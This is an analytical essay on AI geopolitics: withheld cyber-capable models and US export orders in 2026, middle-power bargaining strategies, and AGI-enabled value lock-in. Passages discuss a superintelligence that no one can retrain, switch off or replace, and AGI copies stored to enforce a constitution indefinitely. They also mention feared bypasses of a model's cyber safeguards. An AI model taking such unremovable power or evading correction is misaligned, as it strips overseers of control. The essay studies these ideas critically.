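AI developers began withholding some of their strongest models and features in 2026, mainly because of the risk they posed to computer networks. In April, Anthropic began a limited release of Claude Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing. By June about 200 organisations had access, including the US government, according to NDTV Profit's *Explained* (2026). That month Anthropic released one underlying model both to the public, as Fable 5, and to Glasswing members, as Mythos 5. Fable 5 had safeguards that limited its help with cybersecurity, some of which Mythos 5 lacked.

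In September, OpenAI split access to GPT-6 Astra in a similar way. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that OpenAI would limit the full cyber functions to a small group of testers.

The US government's order of 12 June restricted access by nationality instead. It came three days after Fable 5's release and barred even Anthropic's foreign employees from using both models. According to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this was the first known use of US export controls on a specific frontier model. Anthropic understood that officials feared users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards. According to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*, the company replied that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, and that this did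 not justify recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people.

Al Majalla describes the ban as brief, but it led Anthropic to switch both models off for everyone. The order did not distinguish allies from adversaries, so a British or Japanese company had no more protection than a Chinese one. Under the Diffusion Rule, allies had at least known which restrictions applied to them.

### What China offers

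China's most attractive offer is its open-weight models. Al Majalla reports that trade partners in Africa and Asia like the low prices. Nobody can switch off a model that a customer has downloaded, but the customer may still depend on China for the next version. The same article cites a July 2026 Reuters report that Chinese officials were considering limits on foreigners' access to some advanced AI.

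China has far less hardware to export, because Huawei's output is small and Chinese developers want its chips. American rules also discourage foreign buyers. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips "risks violating" US export rules, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). Many foreign users of Chinese models will therefore run them on American chips and remain exposed to American chip controls.

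Beijing has AI partnerships, mainly with countries in the Global South, and also offers other governments a role in making rules. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. A seat in such a body may appeal to governments that Washington treats as smuggling risks, although it does not provide them with computing power.

### How a third state might choose

A state without frontier developers can compare the two blocs with a simple sum:

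net benefit = capability received − (risk of being cut off × loss if cut off) − cost of switching

Suppose that American technology would be worth 100 to the state over the next five years and Chinese technology 75. The state would lose 100 if it were cut off from either. It now uses American technology and would have to spend 15 to switch. It puts the risk of a Chinese cut-off at 5 percent, which is an expected loss of 5, so switching is worth 75 − 5 − 15, or 55.

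| Situation | Staying with the United States | Switching to China | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% risk of an American cut-off | 95 | 55 | Stay |
| American threats raise the risk to 30% | 70 | 55 | Stay |
| The same threats, and Beijing offers subsidies worth 20 | 70 | 75 | Switch |
| American threats raise the risk to 50% | 50 | 55 | Switch |

Without subsidies, the state switches to China once it thinks an American cut-off is more than 45 percent likely. A state that has not yet invested in either side's technology has no switching cost, so its threshold for choosing China is 30 percent. Threats of a cut-off are therefore most likely to backfire in countries that are only beginning to build their data centres.

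Washington usually makes threats to win concessions. Suppose it demands that the state's data centres turn away Chinese customers, a loss of 20 to the state, and threatens a 50 percent chance of a cut-off if the state refuses. If complying brings the risk back to 5 percent, the state gets 100 − 5 − 20, or 75, and should comply. But if the state expects Washington to change its rules again regardless, complying might reduce the risk only to 30 percent. Complying would then be worth 50, and switching would be better. For its threats to work, Washington must therefore credibly promise continued access to states that comply, and the June order and the shifting tiers have made that harder.

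The state's choice depends as much on the risk of a Chinese cut-off as on the risk of an American one. If Beijing restricted exports of its own models and the state raised its estimate of the Chinese risk to 25 percent, switching would be worth only 35, and the state would not switch even if the American risk were 50 percent.

The calculation leaves out security. Japan depends on American troops for its defence, so it would probably tolerate a much greater risk than it would based on these numbers alone. Many states can also use both sides' technology, as long as the two powers let them.

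### Leakage, sales and subsidies

American controls have repeatedly moved Chinese demand instead of eliminating it. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), as sales of advanced chips to China fell, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers because Chinese companies could rent the chips there. Some chips may also have gone to China itself. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, faces allegations that it funnelled Nvidia chips to China, but says it conducted "legitimate and lawful business".

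The November rule closes much of the rental route but leaves at least one gap. The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions* points out that Chinese companies can still lease data centres inside the United States, although American cloud companies might not risk selling to them. Restrictions on models are harder to sustain. Leicht argues that guarding a frontier model achieves little if others soon publish a similar one.

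Companies that want to sell abroad usually oppose tiers, and their protests helped bring down the Diffusion Rule. American cloud companies have a reason to support the November rule, because it exempts them from the licences their foreign competitors need for chips in the five countries. Analysts at the brokerage CGS International expect the largest American cloud companies to benefit, according to The Business Times' *‘Chilling effect’: US chip curbs could slow Asean data centre growth*. Nvidia and other chip makers have less to gain, since some of their customers will have to wait for chips or go without them.

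Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies, told CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* that he expects the rule to hurt telecoms companies, research institutes and government AI projects that want to own chips, but to affect those renting from American clouds much less. The rule may therefore lead would-be owners to rent instead. Renting makes leaks easier to police, but it also makes a future cut-off quicker and more damaging, which gives a state more reason to look for another supplier.

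So far the governments most affected have tried to reassure Washington. Singapore said it did not condone companies using their links with it to evade other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). Shortly before the rule appeared, Malaysia's trade minister said data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Complying with the rule could be expensive for Malaysia, because only about 30 percent of the data-centre power its government has agreed to supply is for companies linked to American headquarters.

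Their caution may come partly from fear of American penalties. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or a lower export-control status. A government can comply to avoid these penalties and still prepare to depend less on American technology.

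China could make leaving easier by lowering its prices. Subsidising models would cost relatively little because another copy is nearly free, but every chip Huawei ships abroad is one fewer for Chinese developers. Washington might restrict Chinese open-weight models. Charu Chanana of Saxo, a Danish investment bank, told The Straits Times that Chinese developers increasingly fear this. She thinks restrictions would raise costs for businesses around the world, including American companies that have begun using the cheaper Chinese models.

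### Stability or separate blocs

Tiers can make a duopoly more stable if they keep dangerous capabilities from criminals and terrorists without threatening either power. It would help if the two powers agreed on which capabilities nobody else should have, though they need not treat every third country alike. Predictable tiers also matter, because a middle-tier country that can move up by securing its data centres has something to gain besides the favour of one side.

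Wayman distinguishes between two kinds of bipolarity. In one, two powers are far ahead but most other states deal with both. In the other, those states are divided into hostile camps. Tiered access leads to the second kind if states must give up one side's technology to get the other's. The November rule does not require countries to make that choice, and Malaysia can still run Chinese models on American chips, but the rule does put pressure on data centres. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power they provide to Chinese customers from the rest. If many did so, Malaysia could end up with one set of data centres for each bloc.

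Selling complete packages would push countries further apart, because a buyer that gets its chips, models and applications from one side has more to replace if it switches. Enrico Chinello of the Swiss bank Julius Baer told The Straits Times that the market could be splitting into American and Chinese ecosystems, each with its own chips, models and infrastructure. Waltz might have been less worried by this split, since he expected powers that trade little to have less to quarrel about. But they would also lose less by harming each other. For now, China can retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals, and both sides have a trade truce to protect.

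An effective rule could be more destabilising than a leaky one because it would shift the balance faster. Without access to foreign clouds, China would have only about 6 million H100-equivalents in 2027, instead of the 8.8 million the Institute for Progress had expected. If the world total grew 2.5-fold, China's share would fall by almost half in a year instead of by about a quarter. China's nuclear forces would still protect it from coercion, but its leaders would have more reason to fear that their position would keep weakening.

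The American advantage might not last either. Wessner (2026) argues in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that controls can delay China's progress but cannot secure lasting US leadership. As Huawei replaces more foreign chips, a threat to withhold them will matter less to the Chinese government.

According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, Trump seemed at Shenzhen to distinguish between the most sophisticated chips, which the United States would withhold, and less advanced ones, which its companies could keep selling to China. That would give China access to a lower tier of chips instead of shutting it out. China would have something to lose from a confrontation, and its chip makers would face an established competitor at home, though the sales would also help China narrow the gap. Congress may limit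 this option. The consultancy Capital Economics expects December's annual defence bill to include more congressional oversight of chip exports and further limits on China's remote access.

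## What middle powers can do between two AI superpowers

Other governments often have to react to export rules and model bans decided in Washington or Beijing. Middle powers, such as Japan, South Korea, Britain, Canada and the members of the European Union, have valuable AI assets but no frontier developer of their own. They have four basic strategies. They can balance by supporting the weaker superpower so that the stronger one cannot dominate. They can side with the stronger one, which may bring protection and better access but means giving up independence. They can hedge by keeping ties with both, so that a break with either does limited damage. They can also combine into a bloc strong enough to be a third pole.

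### When a small actor decides the outcome

Suppose that two superpowers and a smaller bloc hold 45, 40 and 15 percent of total strength, and that any side with a majority wins. No side has a majority alone, but any two do together, so the bloc with 15 percent is as pivotal as the superpower with 45. If the shares are instead 55, 30 and 15, the largest superpower wins even against the other two combined, so neither of them has any influence, although the bloc's share has not changed.

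The bloc's members also have to act together. If it consists of three states with 5 percent each, the superpower with 45 percent needs only two of them for a majority, while the one with 40 percent needs all three. The larger superpower can therefore make the three compete for its favour and offer each of them less.

Whether middle powers are pivotal in AI depends on what counts as strength. The United States has most of the world's AI compute, so other countries could not outweigh it on compute even if they all combined. But the United States produces far less than half of world economic output, so it needs partners if output is the measure. A small state with little compute or output can also matter if it controls something that everyone else needs.

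### The levers and how long they last

The best-known lever is lithography, the printing of circuits onto chips. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes the Dutch company ASML as the only provider of the extreme ultraviolet machines used to make the most advanced chips. The table lists the main levers, with rough judgements of how well each would hold up if AI helped other countries replace it.

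| Lever | Examples of holders | How long it might last |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | Netherlands | Perhaps longest, because a rival has to master precision manufacturing as well as the design |
| Chip fabrication | Taiwan, South Korea | Years, but less as new factories open in the United States and China |
| Memory chips | South Korea | Years, though an American company already makes them too |
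| Energy | Canada, Australia, Nordic and Gulf states | Until the superpowers can build enough power plants at home |
| Capital | Gulf states, Japan, Europe | Only until AI companies earn enough to pay for their own growth |
| Markets | European Union, Japan, India | As long as foreign customers provide much of the companies' revenue |
| Data centres on their soil | United Arab Emirates, Malaysia, Nordic states | Until the owners can move the work elsewhere |

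AI would probably speed up research more than construction. If replacing a foreign machine normally took six years of research and four years of building and testing factories, AI that made the research ten times as fast would cut the total from ten years to 4.6. If robots then halved the time for building and testing, the total would fall to 2.6 years. Leverage that depends on factories should therefore last longer than leverage that depends mostly on knowledge, but neither is permanent.

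Using a lever can also make it stop working sooner. Siyi Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, gives the example of Japan, which restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019. South Korea responded by developing its own suppliers. Levers differ in how fast they work. A host government could switch off a data centre within hours, but refusing to sell new lithography machines would not stop factories that already have them, at least until the machines needed repair.

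A government may not fully control its lever, either. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) notes that US export rules cover some chipmaking equipment that foreign companies make with American technology. States can also lose a lever before they understand its value. Google bought the British developer DeepMind in 2014 for over $500 million, a sale that Chatham House now regards as a major strategic loss for Britain.

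### Four routes to sovereign AI

Chatham House uses "sovereign AI" to mean a country's ability to influence, develop and deploy AI in its national interest. It considers full independence unrealistic and recommends four routes.

| Route | Example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Specialise in part of the supply chain | ASML in the Netherlands, the chipmaker TSMC in Taiwan | Nobody knows which specialities will matter in the 2030s |
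| Align with one superpower | The United Arab Emirates, through the American Stargate data-centre project | The superpower's priorities may change |
| Share capacity with other states | The European Union | Members may not cooperate, and most still rely on American cloud companies |
| Hedge by combining several suppliers | Japan, with American chips and its own Japanese-language models | The systems are difficult to combine, and all the suppliers' governments may become suspicious |

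These routes can be combined. A country that specialises has more to offer when it aligns. The Emirates used their capital and energy to win favourable terms. Chatham House advises aligned states to put guarantees of access in writing and keep enough expertise to leave if the terms worsen. Such a guarantee, however, might not have helped against the US government's June order on Anthropic's models.

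Hedging suits rich states with strong technical skills and no urgent military threat. Open-weight models make it easier, because a government can adapt several of them without relying on one supplier. But if one superpower pulls far ahead and keeps its best models secret, a hedging state can still choose among suppliers for other capabilities, but not for the one it most needs.

### Davidson's plan to keep access and then bind superintelligence

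In a post for Forethought, Tom Davidson proposes a plan for liberal democracies with influence over AI. He expects American companies to develop superintelligence, after which the United States might produce, say, 99 percent of world output. His plan relies on the United States needing its allies to beat China.

In the first stage of Davidson's strategy, middle powers would keep as much economic and military leverage as possible while AI improves. They would support American foreign policy and demand frontier AI on the same commercial terms as American companies, with comparable access for their armed forces. They would also host data centres, buy large stakes in AI companies and use so much AI that cutting them off would be expensive. Davidson does not recommend that they develop frontier models themselves.

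Access to American AI might be enough to keep middle powers prosperous if foreign factories and businesses keep much of the profit from using it. Suppose American AI companies keep 20 percent of the value that AI creates, and 70 percent of the rest goes to people and companies abroad. Foreigners then receive 56 percent of the total. If the AI companies keep 80 percent, the foreign share falls to 14 percent. Relying on access therefore works much better if several developers compete on price.

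The weak point is what middle powers could do if Washington refused. Davidson argues that they must be willing to turn to China, and ultimately to threaten to sell it the chips and chipmaking equipment that now go to the United States. He admits that this is far outside what governments would consider today. Japan and South Korea would find it especially hard because they rely on American troops, and they would gain little leverage from a threat they would never carry out.

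Later, he suggests, allies could demand "kill switches" that would let them destroy American data centres if the United States withdrew access. The switches would share some of the dangers of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, because a false report that access had been withdrawn could lead an ally to destroy systems it depends on.

The second stage is a backup in case the United States becomes dominant anyway. Middle powers would insist on a superintelligence that refuses to help any country attack them or interfere with their sovereignty. The United States could still become far richer than everyone else, and Davidson thinks it would lose little by agreeing, since it does not particularly want to conquer its allies.

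Davidson's own main objection is that such a promise binds only if nobody can undo it. The American government would have to be unable to retrain the AI, switch it off or replace it with a more obedient one, which means permanently giving the AI political and military power. Outsiders would also struggle to check this, because besides inspecting the training they would have to judge whether people and other AIs could ever overpower the system. Davidson thinks middle powers should press now for smaller steps, such as military AI that obeys international law, because their leverage will shrink as the United States pulls ahead.

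### Leicht's bargain and his $500 billion fallback

Anton Leicht also prefers that middle powers bargain for access to frontier AI rather than build their own. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that they can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. To keep their access open, Leicht wants them to become indispensable at the bottlenecks before and after the model, by supplying chipmaking equipment and data centres, and the factories and clinical trials that turn AI's ideas into products. In return, they would ask for the same access as American customers.

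He would make these deals with companies more than with the US government, since a developer with large investments abroad has a reason to lobby against a cut-off. The approach depends on Washington responding to economic incentives. In *The Moonshot*, written just after the June order, Leicht (2026) doubts that any such incentive binds the present administration. He concludes that if frontier AI also proves decisive for national power, middle powers will need a frontier model of their own.

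He estimates the cost at roughly $500 billion over four years and calls his figures informed guesses.

| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips and the data centres for them | $275–300 billion |
| Measures to keep public support, such as electricity subsidies | $80 billion |
| Staff, many of them from American developers | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
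| Renting computing power until the data centres open | $25 billion |
| Energy | $13 billion |
| Foreign AI agents for programming and research | $3 billion |

The project would operate like a private company, with governments supplying most of the money and owning the result. Leicht thinks it might deploy a frontier model within about two years of the project's launch. Until then it would depend on American chips, so he proposes a "coercion shield", under which the coalition would withhold lithography machines, raw materials and memory chips if Washington blocked chip sales.

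The coalition's likely membership weakens this shield. Leicht considers the European Union, Canada and Australia the most plausible founders and doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join. Without South Korea, the coalition would have lithography but little control over memory chips. The United States could also offer any one member a generous separate deal, the same problem faced by the three states with 5 percent each.

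Leicht sees little point in a cheaper project that stays a few months behind the frontier. If Washington restricts the best models, followers cannot see them to copy them, and if it doesn't, importing them is cheaper. This argument is too strict if older models are good enough for some needs, such as protecting a power grid, and Leicht accepts that followers have some uses. He also expects governments to reject the full project because they would have to borrow heavily for a speculative technology.

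Others hope to make a joint project cheaper. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* suggests that middle powers pool their research and bet on new approaches, such as AI for robots. Leicht thinks American developers would probably find any breakthrough first because they have far more chips. In *The Future's Not Set*, the blogger guywj proposes testing the coalition before spending the money, by having its members combine their existing leverage to bargain for access to frontier AI. If they could not stay united for that, they would be unlikely to finish a $500 billion project.

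### Preserving choice, and what it would cost

Brookings proposes a more modest aim, "modular sovereignty". Middle powers would keep enough capacity in the most important parts of the AI supply chain that losing one supplier would not force them to obey that supplier's government. They would share computing power, large training runs and some data, but each country would control its own applications.

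Brookings sees the best opening for middle powers in industrial AI, where American companies are less entrenched. But China is already formidable there and installed 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. Middle powers should therefore concentrate on hospitals, power grids, railways and other systems whose buyers care about who controls the technology as well as its price.

Leicht's coercion shield and Davidson's plan both depend on threats to cut off supplies. Brookings advises against using control over supplies to apply pressure, because that would invite the confrontation middle powers want to avoid. It hopes mutual dependence will encourage restraint without threats. Washington would presumably recognize the risk of a cutoff anyway, so much of the disagreement is about whether it helps to threaten one openly.

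American spending is hard to match. Brookings reports that US private investment in AI approached $286 billion in 2025, and that five American companies may together spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it for AI. Leicht's project would average $125 billion a year, about 18 percent of that capital spending. The European Union plans to build up to seven AI "gigafactories", or very large data centres, with at least €30 billion (about $35 billion) of public and private money. That total is about 5 percent of what the five companies may spend in one year.

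Governments have much more to spend as customers. Public authorities in the EU buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, so redirecting 1 percent would provide €20 billion a year, twice the public money in the gigafactory plan. Brookings proposes that European, Japanese and South Korean governments commit part of their purchases in advance and open them to one another's suppliers. Airbus grew on binding orders of this kind. Gaia-X, a European cloud project, had little capital and nobody responsible for delivering a product, and it never produced a competitor to the American companies.

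### Could they form a third pole?

*Reconstructing Global Cooperation in a Neorealist Moment* (Meyer, Kastrop and Klasen, 2026) calls for a "Third Pole" coalition spanning Africa, Europe, the Indo-Pacific and Latin America. The coalition would cover much more than AI. Its members would buy weapons jointly, set common digital standards, invest together in data centres and chip factories, and protect workers who lose their jobs. A shared development bank would offer poorer countries an alternative to American and Chinese finance.

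A broad coalition of middle powers would carry more weight but find it harder to unite. Dye (2026), in *The Chances for a “Middle Powers” Strategic Alignment Don’t Look Good*, compares the idea with the Cold War's Non-Aligned Movement, whose members all opposed colonial rule. A new coalition would include both former colonies and former colonial powers. Its members would disagree about Russia, which Europe sees as an existential threat and India sees as a long-standing partner. Britain, France and India do not even accept the label "middle power".

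Dye expects smaller groups to cooperate on particular problems, and Siyi Liu favours small coalitions built around parts of the supply chain. These could give their members useful leverage, but they would not amount to a pole, which has to withstand pressure on everything that matters to it. A group that agrees only about lasers or memory chips could split as soon as Washington threatened tariffs on cars.

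### What governments have done

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, working paper, August 2026) surveyed rules for AI models that can do many kinds of tasks, looking for duties to assess severe risks, independent evaluation, prohibitions, and the reporting of serious incidents. Sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three of these four areas, but only 22 percent of all the provisions were in binding law. No jurisdiction outside the EU had a binding requirement for developers to evaluate their models.

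Most rules apply to the people and businesses that use AI. Prohibitions cover what someone does with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. This makes sense for governments that cannot license or tax the developers, but it also means they often cannot act until harm has occurred.

Joint projects among middle powers have advanced slowly since January, when the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, urged them to work together in a speech at Davos. In June, a policy adviser quoted in BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* said the speech had led to little meaningful follow-up. The same week, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind proposed an American-led AI coalition at the G7 summit. Carney agreed that the United States could lead one, but the summit produced nothing binding (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind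 called for a US-led AI coalition*).

Much of the money still goes to national or European projects. In Japan, 44 companies and organisations have invested in Noetra, which is developing AI for robots and plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips. South Korea supports several competing developers. Both countries also belong to Pax Silica, an American-led supply-chain initiative that the EU joined in June despite initial French opposition. A draft letter from the US State Department, which Reuters reported in August, would forbid members from joining "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". It is unclear whether the department sent it, but Brookings thinks the wording is broad enough to cover a purely middle-power project.

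Middle powers have found it easier to agree on statements. In September, Finland and Norway launched a call for mandatory testing and a possible UN institution to set and verify standards. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), 22 leaders endorsed it, but the leaders of the United States, China and Britain did not. In November, another joint statement, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), said that no state, company or international organisation could manage all the risks alone.

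### Whether a third pole would calm a duopoly

A bloc of middle powers could discourage war by promising to oppose whichever superpower attacked first. If the superpowers had 45 and 40 percent of the three parties' combined strength and the bloc had 15, either attacker would face a majority and could not expect to win. If the bloc instead sold its support to the highest bidder, it could make a crisis worse. Switching from the first superpower to the second would change the balance from 60–40 to 45–55, and the first might attack before losing the bloc's support. The bloc's promise would not deter a superpower that already had 55 percent, because the other two parties together would be weaker.

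Davidson sees arguments on both sides. Stronger middle powers could press the superpowers to slow down, try out different political systems and preserve democracy if it failed in the United States. But having more powers could also lead to more war and more racing, and make it harder to keep biological weapons from spreading.

The risks depend on whether the bloc builds its own frontier AI. If it did, it would add another competitor to the race and another place from which a dangerous model could leak. A bloc that only bargained for access would add neither danger, though its threats could still alarm Washington. But it would be less protected if the two superpowers governed AI jointly and excluded everyone else, because it would have no frontier model of its own.

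A bloc of middle powers that bargains for access and promises to oppose aggression seems more likely to reduce tension between the superpowers than one that tries to overtake them. It could also provide inspectors for an agreement between the superpowers, since each may trust a third party's inspectors more than its rival's. Schwab and colleagues find that middle powers are already building the capacity to observe advanced models, but that almost none of their evaluation bodies has the power to act on its findings.

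## Whether a few dominant actors are enough to prevent value lock-in

Having several AI powers makes it harder for any one to impose its values on the world, but values could still become fixed. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define global value lock-in as the point after which all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set than before, and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. Two governments that each committed permanently to a different ideology could meet this definition. The philosopher William MacAskill builds on their work in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He adds that a locked-in society could still change within a narrow range.

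### How values could become permanent

Rulers have often tried to lock in their subjects' values. Mary I of England burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass, but she died after five years on the throne. Her successor, Elizabeth I, outlawed the Mass, and hundreds of Protestants who had fled abroad came home.

In the argument that MacAskill takes from Finnveden and his colleagues, a government with AGI could avoid Mary's difficulty in four steps:

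1. Train an AGI to understand a constitution and make enforcing it the AGI's goal.
2. Put the AGI in charge, or make every military and police AI obey the constitution.
3. Store copies in several places, so that no single attack destroys them all.
4. Reload the original from time to time to check that later versions have kept the same goals.

The last step would be like asking James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what they meant by the US Constitution instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

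A ruler could also live on as a digital copy. In MacAskill's example, Stalin fills the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Future governments might also design their populations, since most new minds would probably be AIs whose makers choose their preferences. A regime could then create citizens who sincerely supported it, and it would not need to spy on them.

The first rulers to try this could start with temporary control. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", at which leaders use each period in power to secure a longer one. Suppose they have a 90 percent chance of keeping power for ten years. If each following period is twice as long and carries half the risk of losing power, their chance of ruling forever is about 81 percent. If the periods still doubled but the risk stayed at 10 percent in each, they would have only a 35 percent chance of lasting 10,000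 years.

All this is speculative. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this may be the most important century in history, called lock-in a weak point of his own case, partly because no in-depth technical report supported it (*Weak point in “most important century”*, Cold Takes). *AGI and Lock-in* later developed the argument in more detail, but nobody has tested whether an AI's goals can stay unchanged through decades of learning.

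### What a rival can prevent

Permanent control of this kind requires goals that never change, enforcement that never lapses and no outside competitor strong enough to interfere. Under a duopoly or club, only the last condition fails, since each power could still preserve its own goals and police its own territory.

A competitor can conquer a regime, shelter its opponents or embarrass it. In 1952 the US Justice Department urged the Supreme Court to rule against segregated schools partly because segregation supplied material for Soviet propaganda. A sole world ruler would face no such pressure. Sheltering opponents works only if the neighbours disagree with the persecutor. The Albigensian Crusade of 1209 to 1229 tried to eradicate Catharism, a Christian sect, from southern France and killed about 200,000 people. Many surviving Cathars fled to northern Italy, but the Church pursued them there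 too, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe.

Even weak competition can keep a regime from becoming permanent if the competition lasts. If a rival kept the risk of the regime falling at 1 percent a year, the regime would have an even chance of surviving 69 years and almost no chance of surviving a thousand.

But competition might stop if defence became much easier than attack, a possibility MacAskill considers. Castles and trenches favoured defenders only until attackers found ways to overcome them. If technology stopped advancing while defence had the advantage, each power could keep what it held indefinitely. He thinks settling space might produce this result, because star systems may be very hard to conquer. Two rivals could then each keep permanent control of half the available resources, and neither could change how the other ruled.

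### The chance that one of them has good values

The case that a few powers are enough to prevent value lock-in rests on a simple calculation. If each of *n* actors independently has a 10 percent chance of holding values worth preserving, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. The risk of a leak among several developers has the same form, except that here it helps if one actor differs from the rest.

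The actors' values may not be independent, a caveat that also applies to Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's case for several superintelligences. Companies hire from the same universities and may rely on the same AI advisers. The last column of the table assumes a 50 percent chance that all the actors have the same values, good or bad, and a 50 percent chance that their values are independent.

| Number of actors | Chance of at least one with good values, if independent | Chance if all share the same values half the time |
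|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 15% |
| 5 | 41% | 25% |
| 20 | 88% | 49% |

Twenty actors in the last column provide about as much protection as six or seven independent ones. Adding more actors would not raise the chance above 55 percent, however many were added.

The 10 percent may also be too high for the people who gain power. MacAskill thinks would-be dictators are more likely than others to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic. If each of five rulers had a 2 percent chance of holding good values, the chance that at least one did would be about 10 percent, no better than with one ruler at the original odds.

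The correlation between companies' values could weaken over time. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) that people may seem to agree now only because they have not thought very far. Two walkers who set out from the same place are still close after ten metres but may be far apart after a hundred miles. Companies with similar values today could therefore develop quite different ones, unless they fix their values before they diverge.

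Even if the actors' values are independent, adding more actors doesn't increase the average share of power held by actors with good values, which stays at a tenth. More actors therefore help only if what a good actor can achieve is more than proportional to its share of power.

Suppose there are five actors, each with an independent 10% chance of having good values, and that a future in which all of them have good values is worth 100. If good actors achieve value in proportion to their share of power, the expected value is 10, the same as with a single ruler chosen at random. If one good actor is enough to secure 80, the expected value rises to 33. If good actors can secure only 10 whenever the others disagree with them, it falls to 4, which is lower than with a single ruler.

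A good actor in the minority could lose its influence by being outvoted or by selling its share. If five actors held power, four could outlaw whatever the fifth valued most. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* compares this with the criminalisation of MDMA and psychedelic drugs in most rich countries, which a person who valued only pleasure might see as a ban on the best goods money can buy. An actor could also sell its share before understanding what it was worth. In the 1990s, most Russians quickly sold their privatisation vouchers for trivial sums, and a small number of insiders became extremely rich.

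### Trade between people with different values

An actor with a small share can achieve more if others will trade with it. Toby Ord's *Moral Trade* describes exchanges that leave people with different moral views each thinking that the world is better or that their obligations are better met. For example, one person might start recycling if another stops littering. Tomasik's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013) makes a similar case for rivals competing for power, who may expect to gain more from a compromise than from fighting until one takes everything. Pelc's *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* (2025), an early draft, argues that such exchanges depend on social division, so that even opponents and supporters of abortion could find terms that suit both.

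Trade helps a minority most when the two sides want different things. Suppose there are 10 nearby star systems and 90 distant ones. One power owns 80 percent of each kind and the other owns 20 percent. The larger power places 90 percent of all value on the nearby systems, while the smaller one values every system equally. Without trade, the larger power gets 80 percent of what it wants and the smaller one gets 20 percent. If the smaller power trades its two nearby systems for the larger power's 72 distant ones, each gets 90 percent of what it wants.

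If both powers valued every system equally, trading systems could not make both better off than an 80/20 split. They might still benefit by using the same resources for both purposes. If one power valued happiness and the other valued wisdom, they could create a society whose members were both happy and wise. Similar values can't always be combined this way. Two religions that each demand exclusive worship of their own god, for example, would gain little from sharing resources.

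Moorhouse and MacAskill consider trade the most likely route to a future close to the best one possible, but worry that great wealth could make bargains harder. A modest income soon buys enough food and comfort, but someone who already has every comfort may turn to desires without a natural limit, such as owning more galaxies or building more shrines to himself. He will then give up less in return for the same offer, which is a reason to make some bargains early.

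Threats could do more damage than failed bargains. If one power cares about animals and another does not, the second can threaten to mistreat animals unless the first hands over resources. A sole ruler has no rival of comparable power to extort, so this danger is a drawback of having several powers. Actors with good values are probably less willing to make threats, which puts them at a disadvantage. They could lose most of their resources even if nobody ever carried out a threat.

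If some powers carry out their threats, the losses could be enormous. Suppose resources spent on carrying out threats do ten times as much harm as the same resources would do good if spent well. If the powers spent 5 percent of all resources on carrying out threats and the rest well, the future would be worth 45 percent of its potential. At 10 percent, it would be slightly worse than nothing. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore favour trying hard to prevent such threats, but are unsure whether any legal system that reliably prevented them would be stable or acceptable to everyone.

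Vetoes can protect trade or obstruct it. A power that can veto rules for its own territory can refuse a ban that the majority wants. But if every power must approve every exchange, each can hold out for better terms. If each of five powers independently had a 10 percent chance of blocking a deal, the deal would fail about 41 percent of the time.

### Four cases

In a world of two autocracies, each ruler could keep the same goals forever and shape a loyal population. The two might still compete, trade or learn from each other's mistakes. But both rulers would want to stay in power, so they could agree to return each other's refugees or help suppress each other's revolts. In 1849 the Russian tsar sent an army to crush the Hungarian uprising against the Austrian emperor, although Russia and Austria were separate great powers. Having two autocracies therefore protects against one ruler's mistakes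 much better than against the interests both rulers share.

A democracy facing an autocracy offers more protection. Its voters can change their minds, it can shelter dissidents, and it shows the autocracy's subjects another way to live, if they are allowed to see it. But a democracy can turn into an autocracy much more easily than a locked-in autocracy can turn back. If the democracy had a 0.5 percent chance each year of becoming a permanent autocracy, it would have a 61 percent chance of remaining a democracy for a century and a 37 percent chance of remaining one for two.

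The democracy might therefore want to lock in a few rules of its own, such as regular elections. MacAskill points out that not doing so could seem reckless, given the risk of a later fascist takeover. He also suggests that the framers of the US Constitution might have very lasting influence if AGI eventually enforced institutions based on their ideas. Rules that preserve elections and free debate close off fewer futures than rules that fix what people must believe, but even a good constitution may contain errors that nobody has noticed yet.

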